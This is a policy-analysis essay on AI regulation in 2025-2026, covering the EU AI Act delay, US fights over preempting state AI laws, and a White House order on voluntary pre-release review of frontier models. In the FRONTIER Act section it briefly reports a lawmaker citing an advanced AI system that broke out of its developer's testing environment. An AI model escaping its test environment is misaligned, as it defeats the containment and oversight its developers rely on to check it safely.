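The Commission did not assess the harm that a delay might do. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, argues that the Commission counted the savings but ignored the drawbacks. Dropping registration, for instance, would have saved €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, while making it harder for authorities to find companies that had wrongly declared themselves exempt. The centre also doubts that looser rules would mainly help European firms in a market that American companies dominate. An accelerationist could rightly reply that the Commission's savings also leave out products that the rules stop companies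 from building, which is another reason to have done the assessment.

Civil society groups and trade unions asked the Commission not to reopen the Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed the delay, and the EU's data protection authorities warned that it could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. Businesses were not unanimous. Niestadt reports that small firms asked more for guidance and simpler procedures than for changes to the law, and the European Digital SME Alliance said that simplification alone would not end Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Some companies had already spent money preparing for August 2026.

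Campaigners see the Omnibus as a product of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on every digital law and does not measure what the money achieved. The final text gave industry only some of what it wanted. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for the fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 and got them, but these were already the Commission's own final deadlines. It also asked for a full year to start marking AI-generated content, and legislators allowed four months. Other industry groups wanted product-safety laws to replace the AI Act in every sector that already had them, but got this only for machinery.

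### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration objected to European technology rules throughout 2025. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. In April the American mission to the EU urged the Commission to drop its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Shortly before the Omnibus appeared, the Financial Times reported that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with his administration.

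American pressure probably made delay more attractive, since the EU was also negotiating over tariffs. But the US government objected mainly to the EU's rules for online platforms and its duties on general-purpose models, nearly all of which fall on American companies, and it won little on these. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 and left the model duties intact, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break them. The postponed high-risk rules affect European banks, employers and manufacturers at least as much as American laboratories.

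### Old worries and new arguments

The Delors Centre traces the Omnibus to von der Leyen's second term, which began in 2024. Many leaders in her centre-right party thought that the regulation of her first term, above all on climate, had held back growth. She promised to cut companies' administrative burdens by 25 per cent, and in 2025 the Commission proposed ten simplification packages on subjects from the environment to defence, starting with companies' sustainability reporting. Arguments about AI would not explain the nine packages other than the Omnibus.

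Europeans had also been making the productivity argument for decades before von der Leyen became Commission president or e/acc existed. In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber warned in his bestseller *The American Challenge* that American companies were overtaking Europe through better technology and management. In 2000 EU leaders promised to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy within ten years, and in 2007 they set a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 per cent, the same figure von der Leyen chose.

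Techno-optimists contributed to the campaign. Venture investors funded Mistral and organised the 2025 request for a pause, and the French and German governments shared Silicon Valley's view that governments should regulate uses of AI and not models. But the EU kept its rules on models and postponed its rules on uses, the opposite of what Andreessen Horowitz recommended in California. The Commission also did not adopt the manifesto's view of precaution as an enemy of progress. It promised "an AI-first approach", but it justified the delay by citing a lack of standards and said that protection would not fall.

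The new ban shows that European legislators remained far from Andreessen's position. They added it after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Andreessen accepts that governments may ban new bad uses as they appear, and the ban covers people who make such images on purpose. But it also covers companies whose systems foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The American government had rejected this kind of responsibility for toolmakers in the Rytr case.

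Supporters of deregulation were disappointed too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU only gained time.

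## The campaign to override American state AI laws

The United States had no federal equivalent of the European Union's AI law to postpone, so accelerationists in Washington turned to the states, whose legislators were writing most of the country's new AI rules. They asked Congress to override state law with federal law, which is known as preemption. From May 2025 they tried to do this through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order, and by the summer of 2026 their allies in the House were bargaining with Democrats over a bill on frontier models. By early December 2026 they had not got any state AI law struck down, although Colorado had rewritten its own.

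### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption say that a "patchwork" of differing state laws makes it expensive to do business. A company that sells in every state may have to follow fifty sets of rules, and because the legal advice costs about the same whatever the company's size, small firms suffer most. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example in a December 2026 debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Some online safety rules require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He warned that small services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

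The usual evidence for the patchwork is a count of bills. According to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), state legislators introduced 1,134 bills "to regulate AI" in 2025 and enacted 131. The count comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which lists AI legislation of every kind, including studies and rules for a state's own use of AI. North Dakota's entries include a ban on stalking people with a robot, and Montana's include a "right to compute" act that protects people from government limits on computing. Neither would affect many start-ups. Texas, North Dakota and Utah, all run by Republicans, enacted 32 of the 131 laws, while California and New York enacted eight. The data stop on 10 July, before California's governor had signed most of that year's bills, but they show that Republican-run states also contributed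 to the patchwork.

The cost of the patchwork of state laws depends on which laws are in it. The frontier-model laws of California and New York share the same thresholds and much of the same wording, and they put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so overriding them would do almost nothing for a small firm. The case for overriding state laws is much stronger for those on the use of AI in hiring, lending or housing, which apply to ordinary businesses and whose definitions vary by state. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a survey in which 65 per cent of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws (Crenshaw). Their worry is reasonable, though the survey did not measure the costs themselves.

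An article on the New York State Senate's site, *Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, responds to Adam Thierer, who popularised "permissionless innovation", and his co-author Kevin Frazier. It argues that they offer a false choice, because the real alternative to the patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal law. That was true of the first preemption proposals but less so of the later ones. Verdon and Bayeslord's notes on e/acc also give accelerationists a reason to object to preemption, because the notes call for as much variety as possible in laws so that good ones can win out. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, made nearly the same case against preemption when he called the states "laboratories of democracy".

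### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, a figure he reached by adding two amounts.

The first is $39 billion from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or $1.3 trillion over a decade. Wagener assumes that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive and, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent saving on the $1.3 trillion.

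The other $561 billion is extra tax. Wagener starts from the Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise output by 1.5 per cent, or about $660 billion, in 2035. He multiplies each year's gain by 17.3 per cent, the share of output that the government usually collects, and adds up the years. He attributes the entire amount to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to output while state laws remained in force. Penn Wharton's economists did not assume this, and most of the gain would presumably occur without preemption. If preemption increased the gain by a fifth, in line with Wagener's guess about contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total saving about $150 billion.

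Wagener argues that without preemption each state would pass two or three conflicting laws a year until AI adoption slowed to a crawl. His estimate depends on this assumption, and he gives no example of it happening. That makes the estimate weak regardless of CCIA's lobbying for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, which CFO Dive noted. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The later estimate assumes smaller benefits from AI but, unlike the earlier one, has them build up from year to year.

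### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025, when they added a clause to the year's main budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI, without setting federal rules to replace them. Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group set up by people close to e/acc, urged the Senate to keep the clause, arguing that it would pause AI-specific laws while leaving technology-neutral protections in force. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main sponsor in the Senate, compared it to a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet access. Many technology companies credit that law with helping the early internet, but it blocked only one kind of tax and left states' other powers alone.

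Opponents said the clause would do far more than its supporters admitted. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee briefing against the clause, warned that it could block lawsuits by people whom an AI system had defrauded, injured or discriminated against. Supporters later added an exception for generally applicable laws, conceding that the worry had some basis.

The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but must concern federal money in every part. Cruz therefore linked the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.5 billion programme that helps states extend high-speed internet. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, his first version mentioned the programme only in passing and bound every state regardless. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement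 more closely to a new $500 million in broadband money, but the think tank thought the text still put the whole programme at risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters also cut the ban from ten years to five and renamed it a "temporary pause".

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to the five-year version but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

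### Who defeated it, and why they disagreed with each other

Democrats held 47 Senate seats and opposed the moratorium, so they needed only four Republicans to defeat it. State officials made it politically easier for Republicans to join them. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop it. These officials were defending their own powers as well as particular laws. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media campaigned alongside parents whose children had come to harm after talking to chatbots, and the parents' stories were more concrete than forecasts of catastrophe.

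AI safety groups opposed the moratorium mainly because it would have left frontier models without binding rules while the companies building them predicted rapid progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt. Most of these groups want national rules and would accept preemption of state laws if the national rules were strong.

Populist conservatives opposed the moratorium for other reasons. Blackburn said the clause would let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She used "creators" largely for musicians in her state, which had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of a person's voice, and "conservatives" for people who believe that technology companies suppressed their views online. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She said she had voted for the budget bill, which passed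 the House by one vote, without knowing that it contained the clause. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also feared for workers' jobs and was hostile to Silicon Valley's hopes of merging people with machines.

These conservatives accept technology policy made in Washington as long as it protects the people they have in mind. Blackburn's own draft law of March 2026 would override state laws only where they conflict with it. She combined it with a bill on children's online safety and another against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness, and the draft would require audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias, according to Mondaq (2026). Some populists share the safety groups' fears. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat in September 2025 to propose compulsory federal evaluation of advanced models.

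Many Republican voters and officials thought the technology investors around Trump were overreaching. The investors had assumed that Republicans would share their view of state AI laws as the work of overreaching regulators. Populists and Andreessen had both complained of censorship, but Andreessen blamed officials and activists, while populists also blamed technology companies. The investors and populists had worked together to elect Trump and cancel Biden's AI order, but that order was a Democratic president's policy, and many of the state laws now under attack came from Republican states.

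### Order 14365

Cruz said in September 2025 that his idea was "not at all dead". In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, proposed putting a moratorium into the annual defence bill, and Trump backed him. S&P Global (2025) listed the US Chamber of Commerce among the supporters. Butler (2025) describes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* how prominent Republican governors objected again and the leaders drafting the defence bill did not want the moratorium in it. Alan Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes preemption.

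After two attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It opens with the race against adversaries "for supremacy" and repeats the usual argument that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most. Its complaint about ideological bias owes more to conservative politics than to accelerationism. Trump told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to the share of federal broadband money not meant for building networks. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways to override state laws under their own powers.

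All six operative sections of the order require officials to consult Sacks or give him a task, and one told him and Michael Kratsios to draft a preemption law for Congress. That draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The child-safety exception was a concession to the people who had defeated the moratorium. Free-market organisations that had never embraced e/acc also supported the campaign. In January 2026, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity, the group the Koch brothers founded, asked Congress for a temporary override.

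The order's legal basis was weak. A president cannot cancel a state statute, and Butler doubted that either commission could. He also doubted that the government could withhold money Congress had already assigned. He thought the Justice Department had no standing to sue over state AI laws on its own, and predicted that it would join companies' lawsuits instead. The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts.

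In at least one case, political pressure worked better than legal threats. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June and won 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

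### Colorado's law

Trump named only one state law in the order, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, schooling, loans, housing or health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended results that unlawfully disadvantaged a protected group. The businesses using the systems also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the penalty was up to $20,000 per violation, and the state's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called the law "really problematic".

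Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The company argued that the law would force it to retrain its chatbot Grok to reflect the state's views on fairness, in breach of the First Amendment, and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). The government mainly argued that the law itself discriminated, because it exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It also said the law's paperwork would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (Prentzel, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado*, 2026).

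Trump's order warns that the law might make models "produce false results". This concern has some basis, since a hiring tool can predict accurately from past data and still disadvantage a group, and a company that adjusts the tool may lose some accuracy. But the law's duties applied to systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so they would have covered Grok only where someone used it for such decisions.

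No court has ruled on any of this, because Colorado changed the law first. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the yearly assessments. From 1 January 2027 a business must tell people when AI plays a material part in such a decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must document their systems' uses and limits for the businesses that buy them.

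The lawsuit probably did more to speed up the change than to cause it. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 after complaints from businesses, and a group convened by Polis had been drafting a replacement. Most of the Democratic-controlled legislature had accepted the stronger part of the patchwork argument, about costs for ordinary firms. EPIC regretted the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". But the replacement makes it easier for someone to contest a particular decision, which a yearly assessment in a company's files would not have done.

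Enforcement is still on hold. Under the parties' agreement, Weiser cannot enforce the old law or its successor until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026, which gave xAI 28 days to make that request.

The Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota, which has banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused in September to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the free-speech question remains open. The company has appealed. The case is awkward for the administration because populist conservatives cite this kind of product when they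 argue that states should keep their powers.

### New York's RAISE Act

Eight days after Trump signed his order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, later became a target of the industry's election spending. Hochul had insisted on amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, and she signed the final version in March 2026.

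New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it uses SB 53's thresholds, so its full duties fall only on the largest developers. They must publish a plan for managing the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, they must send a new state office a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

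No one appears to have challenged the act in court by early December 2026. For a company as large as Google or OpenAI, it differs from California's law only in setting a shorter deadline and requiring some extra reports and a form listing the company's main owners. The new office may also accept compliance with federal rules in place of some of its own. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits from 2028. In this area the states have mostly copied one another, which weakens the claim that each state will create a different system.

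### From a freeze to a floor

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it light on protection. Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass such a standard in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes. The concessions needed to win Democratic support grew with each draft.

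In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years, while letting them regulate its use. In return, it would have set requirements for large frontier developers, whereas the 2025 moratorium had no comparable requirements. The developers would have had to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

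Critics still rejected the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call (2026)), and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a hard-line conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Fiefia, who later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", signed a letter with 202 other state lawmakers warning that companies would use the clause in court to attack other state laws.

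On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. It narrowed the preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could impose no new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. General laws, rules for businesses that use AI and protections for minors would survive.

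The bill would give the federal government more power over AI companies than Biden's order did. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to pay a licensed outside body to check continually whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods on a final one. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day.

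The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defended it partly in accelerationist terms. Obernolte promised to protect the public "without undermining American innovation", and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that start-ups would be exempt. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

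Trahan dropped ceiling preemption after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

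| Proposal | Limit on the states | Federal rules in exchange | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of laws regulating AI for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | None | In force, with no court ruling against a state AI law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No rules on AI development for three years | Safety plans, disclosure, audits | Discussion draft |
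| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties for developers on transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | Safety plans, audits, outside checks, emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker laws give way | As in July, with more reporting and rules on self-improving AI | Summary published, full text not released |

A federal floor gives the technology industry little of what it wanted. California could keep its law and make it stricter every year, so companies would still have to follow legislation in every state. Schruers says the test is whether companies get one harmonised national approach, and that he does not seek preemption for its own sake. Butler replied in the same debate that Congress could provide this by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to add more. The courts would also have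 to decide what counts as stricter. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to say whether a state law that requires audits is stricter than a federal law that requires public reports.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill, and Trump will still be able to veto whatever they pass.

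## The order on pre-release review of AI models, May and June 2026

While the White House was trying to override state AI laws, some of its senior officials wanted the federal government to examine the most powerful models before the public could use them. They spent weeks negotiating an executive order on this kind of pre-release review, which a government or outside body can carry out. Trump called off the signing on 21 May 2026, hours before the ceremony, and signed a revised version on 2 June. The first version leaked, and comparing it with the signed order shows what the objections changed.

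### What officials feared after Mythos

In April Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

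Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, worried that attackers using AI could cause chaos in the banking system, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. They said Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also pushed for more scrutiny of AI. One unnamed senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light" and recalled days of round-the-clock calls. The Journal's report also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent's reported fear of hackers was reason enough to want an early look at a model that could help them break into banks, whatever he believed about human extinction.

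At first some officials wanted to go further than the order did. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that they publicly compared their plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. E&E News reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that the administration floated a compulsory review early in May and then backed away from it. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives asked Trump to make testing compulsory.

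David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March but still advised Trump, agreed that the worries about Mythos were legitimate. But he said on the All-In podcast that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and its competitors were already keeping such models from the public. Pigman (2026) reported in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that Sacks accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. Sacks was right about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back without a government order. His argument is weaker as a forecast, since nothing obliged the next company to do the same, and by 9 June Anthropic itself was selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

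### From the invitations to the signing

White House staff began briefing the industry on Tuesday 19 May. That week Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the staff secretary Will Scharf also briefed Sacks, who said he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review. *Silicon override* (2026), a republished Washington Post report, attributes this detail to an unnamed person. On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials argued late into the night about how much the order would burden companies, and Sacks began to raise objections.

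According to unnamed officials, Sacks telephoned Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump explained the decision to reporters: "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

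Accounts of who persuaded Trump to postpone the signing rely on unnamed sources and conflict. The evidence is best for Sacks. Politico, Axios and The Washington Post all reported that he intervened, and the Journal later reported that Wiles had told others he changed Trump's mind in a last-minute call. Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. The Post cited three people who said their calls helped persuade Trump, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. One of the Post's sources put both calls on Thursday afternoon, after the postponement, and said Trump then told his staff the order could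 not go forward. Sacks therefore probably stopped the signing, and Musk and Zuckerberg may have reinforced a decision Trump had already made.

Semafor reported that the lobbying worked because Musk and others could appeal to an "accelerationist crowd" inside the administration, including officials at the National Economic Council and some of Vice President Vance's staff. Semafor's sources are also unnamed, but its report is one of the few in the news to place accelerationists, by that name, in particular White House offices. Lennett attributes another remark from that week, that the order was "just something doomers wanted", to Sacks, but Axios attributed it only to an unnamed source, who said separately that Sacks hated the order.

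Ideas may not have been the only cause. The Axios source also said that Trump "just hates regulation", which would have made him easy to persuade. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that some chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies, which might explain a postponement but not a change to the text.

The industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review. Other objections had little to do with accelerationism. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws, which the government's cybersecurity agency normally handles. The source also asked whether companies could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

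On Monday 1 June, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Sacks met at the White House. Sacks now backed the text because its review period was shorter, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Trump signed the order in private the next day.

### The draft and the signed order compared

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences, such as protecting federal networks and hiring security specialists. Section 3 covers the review of models. The table compares the draft that Gizmodo published with the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

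| | Draft, May 2026 | Order 14409, signed 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| When that period ends | Release to "other trusted partners" | Same |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| "Covered frontier model" | Classified test of hacking ability; the director of the National Security Agency decides | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Company and government together | Same |
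| Compulsory licensing | Section 3 does not authorise it | Same wording |
| Commerce Department's role | Drafters consult the head of its standards institute | Drafters consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of the institute |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Same |

The calls to Trump therefore cut the review period by two-thirds and delayed the order by twelve days. The draft already contained the clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the result a "minor win" for the industry in the firm's note *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought Sacks had won a battle but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Companies had pushed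 for 14 days, and Sacks had asked for a shorter period before he went to Trump, so Sacks might have got 30 days without stopping the ceremony.

The larger retreat, from compulsory to voluntary review, took place earlier in May, and no published draft shows who caused it. If accelerationists decisively influenced the policy, they probably did so then, when nobody outside the government could observe the process.

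The 30-day period ends when the company shares the model with trusted partners, though many reports described it as a wait before public release. If those partners then need a month to repair their systems, the public gets the model about two months after the government does. Under the draft, the gap could have been about four months. Neither the draft nor the signed order specifies what to do if a review finds a model dangerous. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the drafters had postponed that question.

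Sacks's main objection was that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, because no company would dare to release a model without the government's approval. He also warned that a later administration could abuse the system. White House officials replied that the order would not bind later presidents. That is true, but a later president would inherit a working test, trained staff and companies used to handing over their models, and so could make the review compulsory far more easily. The bar on licensing is also narrow, since it covers only what section 3 authorises and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged.

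People who disagreed on nearly everything else disliked the signed order. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted stronger protection, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer called it a win for "the military-industrial complex" and feared that officials would use it to control other aspects of AI, including content. The choice of agency gives Thierer's worry some support. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision on which models to cover. The test is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency applies it evenly.

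### Would 90 days have helped China?

Sacks told Trump that reviews could slow American companies and lose them the race with China. A 90-day wait appears to equal more than two-fifths of the seven-month lead Epoch AI estimated. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two lawyers who supported the order, accept that the wait would be "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They add that a laboratory that takes part will release its models later than one that does not. This is a fair complaint about a voluntary scheme, because it puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

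During a review, a developer can still train its next model and use the model under review in its own research. So it mainly loses revenue, while its customers wait for a better tool.

The order would also have covered only models with advanced hacking ability. Developers were already holding some of those back, as Sacks himself said on his podcast, so the order would have added a delay of 90 days minus the time the company would have waited anyway. Anthropic waited about two months between presenting Mythos Preview and selling a model of that class to the public.

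Holding back an American model can slow Chinese competitors, because they can't train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, until they can send it questions. Some officials argued that without a review, Chinese hackers could use new American models against the United States before anyone had prepared defences.

The objection is stronger if reviews pile up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light-touch regulation, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, all six could have been in the queue at once, and CAISI, the government's small testing centre, might not have coped. Sacks also feared delays to minor updates. Officials told him that the 90 days were a maximum and that updates would not have to wait, but neither text exempts them. Shortening the period was therefore sensible, though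 the comparison with China does not show that the United States would have lost its lead because of 90 days of voluntary testing for a few dangerous models.

### The directive of 12 June

Frazier and Rozenshtein had a different worry about abandoning the order. They wrote on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure if a dangerous model appeared, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Trump signed the order a week later and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review, but they faced their first case within ten days.

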